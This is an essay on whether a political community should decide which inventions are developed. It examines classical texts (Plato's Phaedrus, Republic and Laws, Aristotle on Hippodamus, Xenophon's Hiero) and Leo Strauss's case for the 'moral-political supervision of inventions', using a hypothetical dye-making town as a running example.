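# Should a Political Community Decide Which Inventions Are Developed? Classical Arguments Against Unrestricted Technological Progress

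## What it means for a community to supervise inventions

The supervision of inventions is a community's authority to decide, on moral and political grounds, which inventions its members may use and which it will suppress. Most modern states claim no such general authority. They let almost anyone invent, and legislators step in once an invention is in use and its effects are showing, with measures such as speed limits, building codes and rules on what a factory may pour into a river. On an older view, which some readers find in Plato and Aristotle, the community should judge an invention before it spreads and reject it if it would harm the community, even when people want to buy it and it has not yet hurt anyone.

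The dispute is partly about who has to give reasons. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist of technology, described the modern attitude in a 1992 essay, in a passage reprinted in The Frailest Thing's blog post *Langdon Winner On the Separation of Technology and Politics* (2014). In this view, progress comes from private people pursuing their own good, the state helps most by keeping out of their way, and the "burden of proof" lies with whoever would interfere. A defender of supervision rejects that presumption and holds that a willing buyer is not enough to decide whether an invention should be developed. This need not require every inventor to prove an invention harmless, since a community could claim the right to refuse inventions and still rarely use it.

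In practice the contrast is less sharp. Modern states examine medicines before anyone may sell them, and most restrict the sale of explosives. But they do not hold that every invention, a loom as much as a drug, is the community's business. Not every advance examination amounts to supervision, either. Patent examiners mainly check whether an invention is new and whether it works, and hardly consider whether the community would be better off without it.

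### Stages and forms of supervision

People who argue about suppressing inventions often have different stages in mind, which may be discovery, making, publication or use. Suppose a dyer in a small town finds that heating a common mineral with plant ash gives a strong blue at a tenth of the usual price, but also leaves a colourless residue, a few grains of which will kill a person. This finding is the discovery. Making begins when the dyer, or somebody with more money, builds vats and produces dye. Publication is anything that carries the recipe to other people, such as a printed page or an apprentice who moves to another town. Use covers the weavers who buy the dye, the townspeople who wear the cloth, and anyone who finds a purpose for the residue. The order can vary. A chemist may publish the reaction before anyone has produced the dye in quantity, and a workshop may sell the dye for a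 generation without publishing anything.

At each stage, an authority can encourage the invention with money or honours. It can screen the invention, examining it before people adopt it and deciding whether to allow it. It can suppress the invention by preventing people from making, publishing or using it. It can also change the timing, by delaying the invention or by bringing forward something that would make it safer.

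| Stage | Encourage | Screen | Suppress | Change the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Pay chemists to look for new dyes | Review experiments before they begin | Forbid work on the mineral | Pay for work on antidotes first |
| Making | Lend money for vats | Inspect a trial vat before permitting a works | Forbid the process | Permit a works only once a vat exists that destroys the residue |
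| Publication | Reward dyers who teach the recipe | Read the recipe before it goes to the printer | Keep the recipe secret | Hold the recipe until physicians have an antidote |
| Use | Buy blue cloth for public buildings | Test the cloth and the dyers' storerooms before sales begin | Ban the dye and the residue | Open the trade one district at a time |

Some of these acts are much harder than others. Screening at the moment of discovery is difficult because there is no invention yet to examine. A reviewer can judge only the proposed experiment, and the dyer was not looking for a poison. Suppression at that stage can only mean closing a line of inquiry, so the town would lose the blue dye and any other discoveries the mineral might have led to, along with the poison. Once the dye is in use, the authority knows far more, but it has to deal with everyone who owns a vat. Publication is harder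 to reverse than use, because the town cannot make fifty dyers forget a recipe. Anyone who fears the residue therefore has a reason to want a decision before the recipe is published.

An authority can also treat different parts of an invention differently. The town could buy the blue cloth, inspect and license a single works, and keep the recipe secret, thereby encouraging, screening and suppressing the invention all at once. So asking whether somebody is "for" or "against" a technology is a poor way to find out what they would have the community do. Ordinary modern regulation falls mostly in the bottom row of the table. The older view gives the community authority over much more of the table, though how much more depends on the writer.

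### City, regime, art and theoretical science

Four Greek notions carry much of the classical argument, and their usual English equivalents mislead a little.

The city (*polis*) was a self-governing community such as Athens or Sparta, small by modern standards, where politics, religion and culture were not separate. Only a minority of residents had full political rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) explains Aristotle's view that people first form a city in order to survive, but that its lasting purpose is the good life, by which he meant a life of noble actions. He rejected the views that it is a business for making its members rich or an association for promoting liberty and equality. This purpose affects how a city should judge inventions. It has at least to ask whether a cheap blue dye helps its members live well, whereas a business would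 have little reason to refuse the dye, apart from the residue. Writers on the classics often use the word "city" for any political community to which such reasoning might apply.

"Regime" translates *politeia*, for which many translators prefer "constitution", though the word did not refer to a document. Aristotle used it for both the way a city arranges its offices, especially the highest, and the citizens' way of life. He thought that a city which changed its regime was in an important sense no longer the same city. Strauss (1949), in lectures on natural right, connected the two meanings, which look unrelated to a modern reader. He explained that for the classics, the type of person who rules, whether the hereditary noble, the priest, the rich man or the common man, decisively shapes the character of the whole society. On this view, changing who holds power also changes how everyone lives.

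An art (*techne*) is a teachable skill of making or doing, such as weaving, medicine or siegecraft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* warns that the words "craft" and "art" can suggest a modern view of theory as remote from practice. The Greek word did not imply such a gap, and a physician who possessed the art of medicine had knowledge, not merely a knack. An art can spread because it is teachable, so a dyer's apprentice who leaves town takes the art along even though the vat stays behind.

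Finally, theoretical science is knowledge people seek for its own sake. Aristotle sorted the sciences by their aims. Contemplative science, which included physics, aims at truth, practical science at good action, and productive science at useful or beautiful objects. Inventions belong to productive science. He counted politics as practical and gave it authority over the other sciences, writing in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it "ordains which of the sciences should be studied in a state". Even so, on this scheme someone who studies the heavens to understand them is unlikely to produce new machines, so a city might watch its workshops closely and leave its astronomers alone. That separation no longer holds. In *The Crisis of Our Time*, Strauss (1963) traced the change to early modern philosophers who wanted science to serve human power. Once science does, supervising inventions leads to supervising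 research as well.

### Leo Strauss and the classical view

Leo Strauss (1899–1973) was a German Jewish scholar of political philosophy who left Germany in 1932 and made his career in the United States, first at the New School in New York and then, from 1949 to 1967, at the University of Chicago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leo Strauss* explains that most of his writings are commentaries on earlier thinkers. His *Thoughts on Machiavelli* (1958) contains the best-known modern statement of the case for supervising inventions. Strauss attributed the case to "the classics", his name for Plato, Aristotle, Xenophon and the political philosophers who followed them. He thought they understood that nobody can consistently distrust political change and welcome technological change.

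Strauss offers no programme for supervising inventions. In his passage on the subject, he contrasts the inventions a good city uses with those it suppresses, but he names no office or procedure and does not say whether suppression should apply to making an invention, to the recipe for it, or only to its use. Kenneally (2009) observes in *The Use and Abuse of Utopianism* that Strauss wrote virtually nothing on the public policy of his own day. Burns's *Leo Strauss on Democracy, Technology, and Liberal Education* is the first book-length study of how Strauss connected technology with modern democracy. In making that connection, Strauss was interested in the origin and health of liberal democracy rather than the licensing of particular industries.

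The ancients may not have believed that a community should supervise inventions. It is more widely accepted that they were wary of technology. The Frailest Thing's *being with technology* (2013) summarises the philosopher Carl Mitcham, who distinguished ancient scepticism about technology from the optimism of the Renaissance and Enlightenment and from Romantic uneasiness. But people can be wary of technology without wanting the community to supervise it. The Frailest Thing's *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (2019) reproduces Winner's argument that both classical and modern thinkers kept technology and politics separate. The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Moral Discourse, and Political Communities* says the ancients did so because they looked down on the mechanical arts and manual labour. If that explanation is complete, Strauss attributed to the ancients a doctrine they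 did not hold.

The two readings are probably closer than they look. Winner found that both ancient and modern life lacked a public place where citizens deliberate about technology. Strauss gave the decision to a "good and wise city", and in his 1949 lectures he took the classics to believe that the wise should in principle rule without answering to the unwise, though in practice they would need consent. Such a city could supervise inventions without its citizens debating them. Winner's claim about deliberation is therefore compatible with Strauss's claim about supervision, which can be tested only against the ancient texts.

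### Three grounds for refusing an invention

A community might refuse an invention because it could kill many people, corrupt character or customs, or upset the distribution of power. Arguments for supervision tend to shift between these reasons, even though they require different evidence and appeal to different people.

Modern states most readily accept the danger of destruction as a ground for supervising inventions. Careless dyers may let the residue in their vats into the river, and storage rules with inspections deal with that tolerably well. But a person who wants to poison the well will ignore the rules. If any dyer can make the residue for pennies, the town has a great many people to watch, and missing one is enough for the well to be poisoned. The more harm an invention lets a single person do on purpose, the less a rule about its use can achieve, and the stronger the case for acting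 when it is made or published.

Modern readers find corruption harder to take seriously. Suppose that in this town only magistrates have ever worn blue, because only they could afford it, and that the custom has helped maintain respect for their office. Cheap dye ends the custom within a season. Perhaps the young also start to compete in dress and spend on cloth what their parents spent on festivals. Nobody dies as a result, but Aristotle's city could still object because it exists for the sake of how its members live, while a liberal state would mostly have no grounds to do so. As Strauss described it, the modern project relied more on political and economic institutions than on the formation of character to improve society, and it separated law from morality. On those assumptions, cheap cloth is simply a gain. Strauss doubted the assumption behind that conclusion and asked whether affluence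 is even necessary for virtue and happiness.

This ground is hard to apply because almost any change of habits looks like corruption to people attached to the old ones. The magistrates' blue may have been a bad custom that propped up bad magistrates. To refuse the dye for the sake of custom, the town has to decide which customs are worth protecting, and its citizens are more likely to disagree about that than about poison in the well.

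For the distribution of power the fullest modern statement is Winner's own. People usually judge machines by their efficiency and their environmental side effects; Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, takes up the claim that they can also judge them by the forms of power and authority they embody. Lippard (2010), in *Winner's techne and politeia, 22 years later*, lists five mechanisms from another of Winner's essays:

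- Transport and communications let a few centres control events at a distance.
- New techniques raise the size at which an organisation works best.
- The rational running of a large technical system produces a hierarchy of its own.
- Large centralised systems crowd out other kinds of activity.
- The organisations that run such systems gain power over the political influences that are supposed to control them.

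Most of this could happen in the dyer's town. Suppose the process works best in house-sized vats beside a river, and only one family can afford to build them. The small dyers close, and within ten years half the town works for the family, which also picks the magistrates. In Greek terms the town now has a different regime, and since a regime is also a way of life, an objection about power soon becomes an objection about character. The two objections are still worth separating, because a change in who holds power may be an improvement. A cheap printing press threatens an oligarchy, so the objection about power would give the oligarchs a strong reason to refuse it. Strauss allowed that the classics might have favoured inventions under a tyranny, where change is desirable.

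An invention can pass one of these tests and fail another. A line of signal towers that carries the capital's orders to every village within the hour kills nobody and need not change anyone's manners, but it may end local self-government. A new game of chance may ruin a generation's habits without changing which families hold office. The dye, as first described, arguably fails all three tests, but that depends on the details. If a chemist finds a way to burn off the residue inside the vat, the danger of poisoning disappears, but the objections about custom and power remain.

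Worse, a remedy for one problem can worsen another. The obvious way to guard the poisonous residue is to license a single walled works and count what leaves it, but this gives one family control of the whole trade. If the town prevents that by spreading the process among forty small dyers, there are forty places from which someone could steal poison. Better vats might narrow the conflict, and the town might reasonably wait for them. Until they arrive, it has to accept one of these risks or keep paying the old price for blue.

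## What Plato, Aristotle and Xenophon wrote about new arts and new laws

The claim that the ancients wanted cities to supervise inventions depends on a few passages, most of which concern songs, laws, schooling or public honours. A ruler judges new arts as such in only one of them, a story about the invention of writing.

### Theuth and Thamus

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented number, arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and letters. Theuth took his inventions to Thamus, the god who ruled Egypt from Thebes, and said the other Egyptians ought to have them. Thamus asked what each was good for, and praised or blamed it accordingly. Theuth promised that writing would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expected the opposite, because people who relied on written marks would stop exercising their memories. He said that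 by reading widely without a teacher they would come to seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant, and would be hard to get along with.

Before giving his opinion of writing, Thamus states a principle that matters more for the supervision of inventions. One person can produce an art, but the ability to judge whether it will help or harm its users belongs to someone else. He says that Theuth, as the father of letters, is so fond of them that he credits them with the opposite of their real power. If Thamus is right, a city should listen to an inventor's account of how a thing works but discount his account of what it will do to people. In the terms of the dyer's town, Thamus steps in at publication, when the discovery already exists and the two gods are discussing whether to pass it on.

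In Socrates' story, Thamus condemns writing but issues no decree against it. Socrates never says what Thamus did next, and Plato's readers knew that Egyptians could write. Socrates also leaves out Thamus's verdicts on astronomy and dice, because they would take too long to repeat. When Phaedrus teases him for making up Egyptian stories, Socrates does not deny it and answers that only the truth of what a story teaches should matter.

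He concludes that written words can remind a reader who already knows the subject, but the reader cannot question them and the author cannot control who reads them. A sensible man will therefore write for amusement and to store up reminders for his old age, but do his serious teaching in conversation. This advice is for authors, and Plato himself published it in a book. It gives a city no reason to withhold writing from its citizens.

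### Rich potters and new music

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates argues that wealth and poverty both spoil the arts. A potter who grows rich becomes idle and careless, and one too poor to buy tools works and teaches less well. Socrates is worried that the pots will get worse, although people sometimes use the passage as an ancient authority against economic growth. He wants the city to have good potters with decent equipment, which does not suggest that he distrusts craft.

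Socrates goes on to connect wealth and poverty with luxury, idleness and innovation, but the English word "innovation" is misleading here. Godin (2012), in *Innovation and Conceptual Innovation in Ancient Greece*, traces the Greek terms translated this way and finds that Plato and Aristotle mostly used them for political change, with a strong suggestion of subversion. Translators often render the same terms as "revolution". So Socrates is probably talking about unrest rather than technical improvements such as a better kiln. If a better kiln made potters rich and their riches led to unrest, the objection would be to the wealth, which could equally come from a lucky find of clay. The city could tax the potters instead of refusing the kiln.

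Socrates is much stricter about music. He wants the city's overseers to guard against innovation in music and gymnastics because, in a translation that Godin quotes, the modes of music never change "without unsettling of the most fundamental political and social conventions". He accepts new songs but not a new way of singing. Lawlessness, he says, enters unnoticed as play, then spreads to people's characters and pursuits and finally to the laws and the constitution. In an earlier passage of the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in the 1930s, Socrates asks whether warriors would have any use for certain modes, and he keeps only the Dorian and the Phrygian.

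### Egypt's fixed forms and children's games

Plato's *Laws*, which R. G. Bury translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1926), is a conversation in which an unnamed Athenian, the Cretan Clinias and a Spartan draw up laws for a new city in Crete. The Athenian admires Egypt. He says that the Egyptians long ago decided which postures and tunes were good, posted the list in their temples, and forbade painters and other makers of images to add to it. He claims that Egyptian paintings and carvings from ten thousand years ago are no better and no worse than those of his own day, and insists that he means the number literally. Clinias calls this marvellous, and the Athenian replies that it is worthy of a statesman.

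The Egyptian ban is the closest example in Plato of a city freezing an art, and the Athenian accepts the consequence that Egyptian painters have not improved in all that time. But he remarks in passing that other things in Egypt are bad, and his reasons for the ban apply to songs and images. He argues that choral performances represent good and bad characters, and that people grow like the things they delight in, so the young must learn to delight in the right ones. This argument is hard to apply to machines such as pumps.

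Plato's Athenian complains that every state treats children's games as trivial, when they decide whether its laws will last. Children who always play the same games with the same toys leave the serious laws undisturbed when they grow up. Where the games keep changing, children have no fixed standard of what is proper, and they most admire whoever brings in some new shape or colour. He says a state can have "no worse pest" than such a man, because he changes the characters of the young without anyone noticing. Children who innovate in their games become men unlike their fathers, who want a different way of life and therefore different laws. The Athenian compares this to a change of diet, which makes a body used to its old food ill even if the new diet has an excellent reputation.

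Toys are manufactured, so this passage bears on inventions in the ordinary sense. A dyer who fills a town with cheap blue cloth resembles the man with the new colour whom the Athenian calls a pest. But the Athenian also says that change away from something bad is not dangerous, and that changes in outward forms matter less than frequent changes in what people approve and disapprove of. By that standard, a new loom matters little until it changes what people admire.

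The Athenian also proposes new practices when he thinks custom is wrong. He wants children to learn to use weapons with both hands, since he blames nurses and mothers for the weakness of the left. He wants girls to ride and shoot like boys, against the practice of nearly every Greek city, and cites as evidence the Sauromatian women near the Black Sea, who already do. For the procedure of the public courts, he has the Law-wardens, the city's senior guardians of the laws, collect good ordinances from other states, amend them and test them by experience. They seal an ordinance as "absolutely unchangeable", in Plato's phrase, only once it has proved satisfactory.

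The Athenian forbids poets to show a new composition to any private person until the appointed judges and the Law-wardens have seen and approved it. A board of men aged at least fifty adopts, rejects or revises each older song. The board takes advice from poets and musicians but rarely trusts their tastes. These rules apply Thamus's distinction between the maker of an art and its judge by assigning the judging to officials. If somebody brings a hymn that is not on the approved list to a festival, the priests and priestesses expel him, and if he resists, anyone may prosecute him for impiety for the rest of his life.

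### The travelling observers and the dawn council

The rule for poets covers only their compositions, while the provisions for travel near the end of the *Laws* cover almost anything a citizen might learn abroad about laws, education or the knowledge that bears on them. Of all the rules these authors discuss, the travel provisions come closest to a general procedure for screening novelties, though the novelties they screen are foreign practices and ideas.

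Plato's new city lives off its land and does not engage in commerce. He writes that when cities mix, their characters blend and strangers bring in new customs, which makes no difference to a badly governed city but does great damage to a well governed one. The Athenian nevertheless rejects closing the border completely, because he thinks it is impossible and would make the city look churlish to its neighbours, whose good opinion is worth having.

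So he restricts who may leave. Nobody under forty may go abroad, and nobody of any age may go as a private person, though military expeditions do not count. The city sends heralds, embassies to the great religious festivals, and observers. An observer must be over fifty, have a high reputation in war and other affairs, and get permission from the Law-wardens. He may travel for as many years as he likes until he turns sixty.

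The Athenian wants to send the observer because a city with no experience of good and bad men elsewhere cannot become fully civilised, and will keep its laws out of habit alone, without understanding why they are right. He says there are always a few inspired men, and they appear as often in badly governed cities as in well-governed ones. The observer is to look for them so that the city can confirm its sound laws and amend its deficient ones.

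When the observer returns, he must go at once to a council that meets every day between dawn and sunrise. Its members are the priests who have won the city's award of merit, the ten senior Law-wardens, and the current and former Presidents of Education. Each brings a younger man, between thirty and forty. The council discusses the city's laws, anything relevant that its members have learned from abroad, and any branch of study that makes legal questions clearer. The younger men must work hard at whatever studies the older members approve. The observer tells the council about anyone he met who had something to teach on legislation, education or the rearing of children, and adds his own observations.

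The council then judges the observer. If he has come back no better and no worse, its members praise his zeal. If he has come back much better, they praise him more and honour him after his death. If he appears corrupted, he may not associate with anyone, young or old. He can live out his life in private so long as he obeys. If he disobeys and a court convicts him of meddling with education and the laws, he is put to death. If magistrates fail to bring him to court when they should, it counts against them when the city awards honours for merit.

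This screening procedure is quite thorough. It controls who goes looking, brings the findings to a single body before anyone else hears them, and guards against the searcher being won over by what he found. It is also meant to let things in, so a council that never approved anything would be failing at half its job. But the Athenian leaves out details an official would need. He gives no voting rule, and he does not say whether the council's approval changes a law or only adds a subject to the young men's studies. Most importantly, he offers no test for corruption. An observer who returns convinced that Athens manages its courts better may have learned exactly what the city sent him to learn, or he may have been corrupted in the way the statute describes. The ten Law-wardens who help decide between these would be judging a man who has just criticised their own courts.

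The procedure also begins at the border, so it does not cover what a citizen invents at home. Separate officials receive foreign merchants at markets, harbours and public buildings outside the city, and take care that the merchants introduce no innovation. These officials may have inspected new goods, or they may have watched only for sedition, since Plato's verb is *neoterizein*, the same political verb that causes the difficulty in the *Republic*. Distinguished foreigners receive a warmer welcome. A visitor over fifty who comes to see something of exceptional beauty, or to show the city something of that kind, may go unannounced to the doors of the rich and wise.

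In one passage the Athenian does regulate the products of workshops directly. Worshippers may offer the gods white cloth, but no more than one woman can weave in a month, and no statue larger than one sculptor can finish in a day. They may not use dyes except for military decorations. These rules limit the use of old arts but do not address whether anyone may improve them.

### Aristotle's reply to Hippodamus

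In the second book of the *Politics*, Aristotle examines the ideal constitution of Hippodamus of Miletus, a town planner who laid out Athens's port at Piraeus and who, without ever having held office, drew up a city of 10,000 citizens in three classes. Hippodamus wanted a law to honour anyone who discovered something useful to the city. Aristotle says that this sounds attractive but is not safe. It may encourage informers, and under the pretence of a public service somebody may bring in measures that destroy the laws or the constitution. He then takes up the wider question of whether a city should change its laws at all, even for better ones. The case for change has several parts:

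- Medicine, gymnastics and every other art have gained by departing from tradition, so if politics is an art, it should gain in the same way.
- The old customs were barbarous. Greeks used to go about armed and buy their brides, and under a law at Cumae an accused man was guilty of murder if his accuser could produce enough witnesses from among the accuser's own relatives.
- People want what is good, and not merely what their fathers had. The first human beings were probably no wiser than ordinary or even foolish people today.
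- A written law has to be general, while actions are particular, so no code can be right in every detail.

Aristotle grants that these arguments justify changing some laws in some cases. But he says the analogy with the arts is false, because a law has no power to make people obey it except habit, and habit takes time to form. A better treatment for fever works on the first patient who receives it, while a better law of debt works only if people obey it, which they do partly out of habit. If a city improves that law slightly every spring, the citizens learn to think of the law as whatever happens to be in force this year, and they obey all the city's laws a little less readily. So when the advantage is small, Aristotle advises leaving the error alone, since the citizens will gain less from the correction than they lose by getting into the habit of disobedience. He closes by asking whether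 all laws should be open to change, whether this should be so in every state, and whether anyone may propose a change or only certain people, but he leaves these questions for another occasion.

Scholars disagree about Aristotle's view of innovation. Godin thinks Aristotle accepts gradual change but treats innovation as subversive. Elisabetta Poddighe rejects that reading in her chapter of Poddighe and Pontillo's *Resisting and justifying changes* (2021). She argues that Aristotle judged each political innovation by the size of its benefit, by whether its author sought the common good or his own, and by whether somebody competent controlled it. On her reading, he objected to Hippodamus's method of rewarding large and small improvements alike under a general law, not to innovation itself. Thornton Lockwood's *Politics II* divides commentators between a "progressive" and a "Burkean" reading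 of Aristotle, the latter named after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of inherited institutions. Lockwood places Strauss in the Burkean group. Jacques Brunschwig, whom Lockwood cites, thinks Aristotle's chapter poses a real puzzle with no solution.

Poddighe's reading of Aristotle seems stronger than Godin's. Aristotle says explicitly that some laws should change, and he proposed large changes himself. Lockwood points out that Aristotle's plan for citizens to own land privately but share its use departed radically from the practice of most Greek cities, and that he praised new inventions for defending a city under siege. Godin's case is stronger on vocabulary, since Aristotle's words for innovation usually have a negative sense, but Aristotle could use them that way and still accept many innovations.

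It is less clear whether Hippodamus meant to honour inventors in the modern sense. D'Angour (2011), in *Loosening the grip of the past*, translates the proposal as a reward for "inventions of benefit to the state", which suggests that it could cover technical devices such as a new crane. Poddighe takes the honours to be for political innovators. D'Angour's version is possible, since the wording is broad and Hippodamus was a technical man himself. But Aristotle's objections make sense mainly if the discoveries are laws, or information about other citizens. A new crane would not obviously threaten the constitution, though it might lead to lawsuits if a rival claimed that it was not new. That would fit Poddighe's explanation of the remark about informers, which is that a legal reward invites prosecutions over false claims to novelty. Aristotle points out that Hippodamus made such a claim himself,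 when he presented public support for war orphans as his own idea although Athens and other cities already had it.

### The shuttles that weave by themselves

Aristotle imagines a radically new technology in the first book of the *Politics*, while explaining what a slave is. He calls a slave a living tool, and says that master craftsmen would need no assistants, and masters no slaves, if every tool could do its own work on command or by anticipating what was wanted. His examples are the legendary statues of Daedalus and tripods of Hephaestus, and shuttles that weave and plectrums that play the lyre by themselves.

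Modern readers tend to find this passage prophetic, and it does show that Aristotle saw how a change in tools could end a relation of power. He does not say whether that would be a good thing, and he neither urges anyone to look for such a shuttle nor warns the city to suppress it. He mentions it only as an impossibility, to explain why households have slaves. Still, the passage is a difficulty for the view that Aristotle wanted inventions supervised for their effects on the regime, because he describes an invention that would overturn the Greek household and does not ask whether a city should allow it.

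Aristotle may not have expected cities to face the question of which inventions to develop. In criticising Plato's proposal for common property, he observes that almost everything has already been discovered. That remark is about social arrangements, and it probably stems partly from the common ancient belief that civilisation had risen and fallen many times. But Godin quotes a related passage in which Aristotle advises cities to make full use of past discoveries "while endeavouring to find what has not" yet been discovered.

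### Xenophon's prizes

Xenophon enthusiastically recommends rewarding useful discoveries, much as Hippodamus did. In Xenophon's *Hiero*, the poet Simonides advises Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, on how to become popular. He says a ruler should leave punishments to subordinates and hand out prizes himself. Greek cities already did this with choruses, and Simonides would extend it to good order, horsemanship, courage and honest dealing. He would give prizes to the farm or village with the best cultivation, since farming is the most useful occupation and the one with the least competition. He would honour merchants, if trade benefits the city, and reward anybody who discovered a way of raising revenue "without hurting anyone". Once people know that no good suggestion will go unrewarded, many will start to investigate useful subjects, and "an increase of discovery and achievement is bound to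 come". Simonides tells Hiero not to worry about the cost, because people spend large sums on horse races to win a small prize.

Poddighe takes it as a sign that Aristotle had nothing against rewards as such that he knew of similar proposals for rewarding public benefactors and did not attack them. His silence is limited evidence, but a practical difference between Hippodamus' scheme and Simonides' supports her. Hippodamus wanted a law, which would let people go to court when they thought the city had cheated them or a rival had won by fraud. Simonides suggests prizes that the ruler awards as he sees fit, so Hiero can ignore a suggestion he finds dangerous and no one can sue him for it. Aristotle's worry about informers would not apply to Simonides' scheme, although his worry about clever men with harmful proposals still might.

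Simonides' only safeguard is the phrase about hurting no one, and it applies only to new sources of revenue. He does not propose examining schemes in advance or say who would decide whether they were harmless, though presumably Hiero would. He is also advising a tyrant, so a reader who thinks the classics distrusted invention in good cities can reply that a bad regime has less to lose from change. That reply is harder to make about Xenophon's *Ways and Means*, a plan for restoring the finances of Athens. According to Godin, Xenophon noticed that few people were opening new silver mines because the risk was too great for one investor. He suggested that private investors pool their money and that the city buy slaves and hire them out to the mines. He recommended starting gradually, but he was plainly trying to get a democracy to take on more technical and commercial risk.

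### An office that no one proposed

None of the passages above proposes an office to examine machines, tools or manufacturing processes before people use them, and the scholars do not point to such a proposal elsewhere. Godin's account of innovation in Xenophon, Plato, Aristotle and the later historian Polybius includes controls on games, music, dance, painting, foreign customs and constitutional change. He writes that the Greeks accepted novelty in arts and knowledge so long as it left the divine and natural order alone, and that Polybius applied the word for political innovation to new weapons without disapproval. Poddighe and Lockwood both treat the chapter on Hippodamus as a discussion of laws and constitutions. None of these scholars was looking for an office that vetted machines, so their silence does not prove that no Greek thought of one. But if Plato or Aristotle had proposed one,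 someone writing about Greek attitudes to novelty would very likely have noticed.

Aristotle comes closest to giving the community a say over inventions in the fifth book of the *Politics*, which Godin also quotes. Because men start revolutions for reasons connected with their private lives, Aristotle wants an authority to watch those whose way of living does not suit the constitution. Such an authority could easily take an interest in the family that got rich from the dye vats, but it would be judging the family's behaviour after the vats were already running, and would treat the dye as evidence at most.

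Plato never describes an office for vetting inventions. In the *Phaedrus*, Thamus judges arts in general, but he is a god in a story, with no procedure and no recorded decision. In the *Laws*, the judges of poets and the dawn council have procedures, but they deal with songs, customs and laws. A reader can get such an office only by combining the subject matter of the *Phaedrus* with the procedures of the *Laws*. Plato may well have approved of the combination.

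The difficulty is worse with Aristotle, because the obvious reading of his chapter supports the opposite view. D'Angour, in a passage from the same book reproduced on the blog laudator temporis acti, concludes that Aristotle drew a line between *techne*, or art, and *nomos*, the field of law and politics. Poddighe thinks he drew it between changes whose benefit has to be measured and changes whose benefit does not. Their disagreement matters little here, because both take Aristotle to accept that change in the arts has been beneficial. His reply to the reformers also depends on the arts being unlike law. If he had thought new techniques were as dangerous to a city as new laws, he would have needed a different reason to call the analogy false.

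Aristotle's argument can still apply to technology indirectly. Some inventions force a city to change its laws, as when cheap blue cloth undermines a rule that only magistrates may wear blue. If such inventions arrive every few years, the city must keep rewriting its laws, which weakens the habit of obedience in the way Aristotle described. He would then have a reason to care about the pace of invention, and perhaps to prefer a few large improvements to many small ones. But this inference depends on a premise he did not supply, that new arts often force changes in the law. Even with that premise, the argument would only give a city grounds to refuse a trivial novelty that upset an important law, not a better plough.

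There are at least two possible explanations for why the *Laws* has no such office. Plato's citizens leave the crafts to other people, do not engage in commerce, and travel only with permission, while officials at the harbour watch foreign traders. He may have thought that a dangerous machine was unlikely to get into such a city, so no further guard was needed. Or he may have thought tools beneath a lawgiver's notice. The Athenian's remark that most kinds of work are unworthy of a gentleman fits the second explanation slightly better, but he makes it while discussing physical training, not machines.

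## The argument for supervision, premise by premise

Plato and Aristotle never proposed an office for vetting inventions, so Strauss must have inferred much of the doctrine he attributes to them from their views on change in general. He states it near the end of *Thoughts on Machiavelli*, in a passage that Burns (2021) quotes in *Leo Strauss on Modern Democracy, Technology, and Liberal Education* alongside parallel ones from Strauss's other works. Strauss writes that the classics were, for nearly all practical purposes, what people now call conservatives, but that they saw, as many conservatives today do not, that distrust of political change has to extend to technology. They therefore did not favour encouraging inventions, except perhaps in tyrannies, and they "demanded the strict moral-political supervision of inventions". Strauss concedes an exception for weapons, because a city has to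 defend itself.

He also explains that the classics were not more worried because they believed periodic natural cataclysms would destroy civilisation, halting any excessive growth of technology before humanity became subject to its own inventions. Their supervision therefore did not have to last forever, but anyone who revives the argument without that belief needs supervision to last much longer.

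### The parallel passages

In *What Is Political Philosophy?*, Strauss writes that the classics rejected democracy because they took the aim of human life, and therefore of society, to be virtue and not freedom. He claims that modern people disagree with the classics about democracy only because they have a higher opinion of technology. The classics, he says, expected arts free from moral and political control to bring either disaster or the "dehumanization of man". In *Natural Right and History*, he describes the disaster more specifically, writing that uncontrolled technology, once joined with science, has made "universal and perpetual tyranny a serious possibility". In an essay on Xenophon's *Hiero* in *On Tyranny*, he says that present-day tyranny differs from the ancient kind because it rests on the conquest of nature and the spread of scientific knowledge. He thinks the classics knew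 that both were possible and rejected them as "destructive of humanity".

Strauss supports this last claim with a few rather thin references to ancient texts. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates asks whether people who study the heavens hope to make wind and rain whenever they like, or are content to know how these things happen. Empedocles, a philosopher who wrote in verse, had promised a pupil these powers. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates remarks that the ancients hid their teaching in poetry, while recent thinkers state it openly so that even cobblers can learn it. These passages show that Greeks could imagine power over nature and a public that learned science, but nobody in them rejects either on the grounds that it would destroy humanity.

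The passages also describe different dangers. A reader who cares nothing for ancient ideas of virtue can still fear a tyrant whom nobody can overthrow, and could support controls on surveillance or weapons for that reason alone. Dehumanisation is a less familiar worry. It covers the case in which nobody dies and nobody loses a vote, but people come to live worse lives because of what they have invented. To supervise inventions for that reason, a city needs an argument about character, which one can reconstruct from Strauss's remarks as follows:

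1. A community exists to make its members good, and not for the sake of ease or power.
2. Good character depends on stable habits and laws.
3. New technology changes habits, so anyone who distrusts political change should distrust technological change as well.
4. The people who invent and buy new things do not weigh these effects.
5. The community can judge them.

Therefore the community should supervise inventions.

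Strauss explicitly says that society aims at virtue and that distrust of political change should extend to technology. He shares Aristotle's view that laws depend on habit. He never argues that inventors and buyers overlook an invention's effects on character, but if they considered those effects, a city could leave the decision to them. He supports the community's ability to judge only by giving the decision to a "good and wise" city. A real city's ability would depend on who the judges are and how far anyone can foresee what an invention will do.

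Even if all five premises are true, they support less than the word "strict" suggests. They give a city a reason to examine inventions, but a city that examined every invention might still approve nearly all of them.

### Whether a community exists to form character

Liberals deny that a state may impose one idea of virtue on people who disagree about the good life. Suppose a quarter of the dyer's town belongs to a sect that thinks bright clothes honour God, while the magistrates think such clothes encourage vanity. If the town bans cheap blue dye to protect modesty, it makes the sect live by a judgement it has no reason to accept. Banning the dye because of its poisonous residue is different, since the sect does not want poison in the well either.

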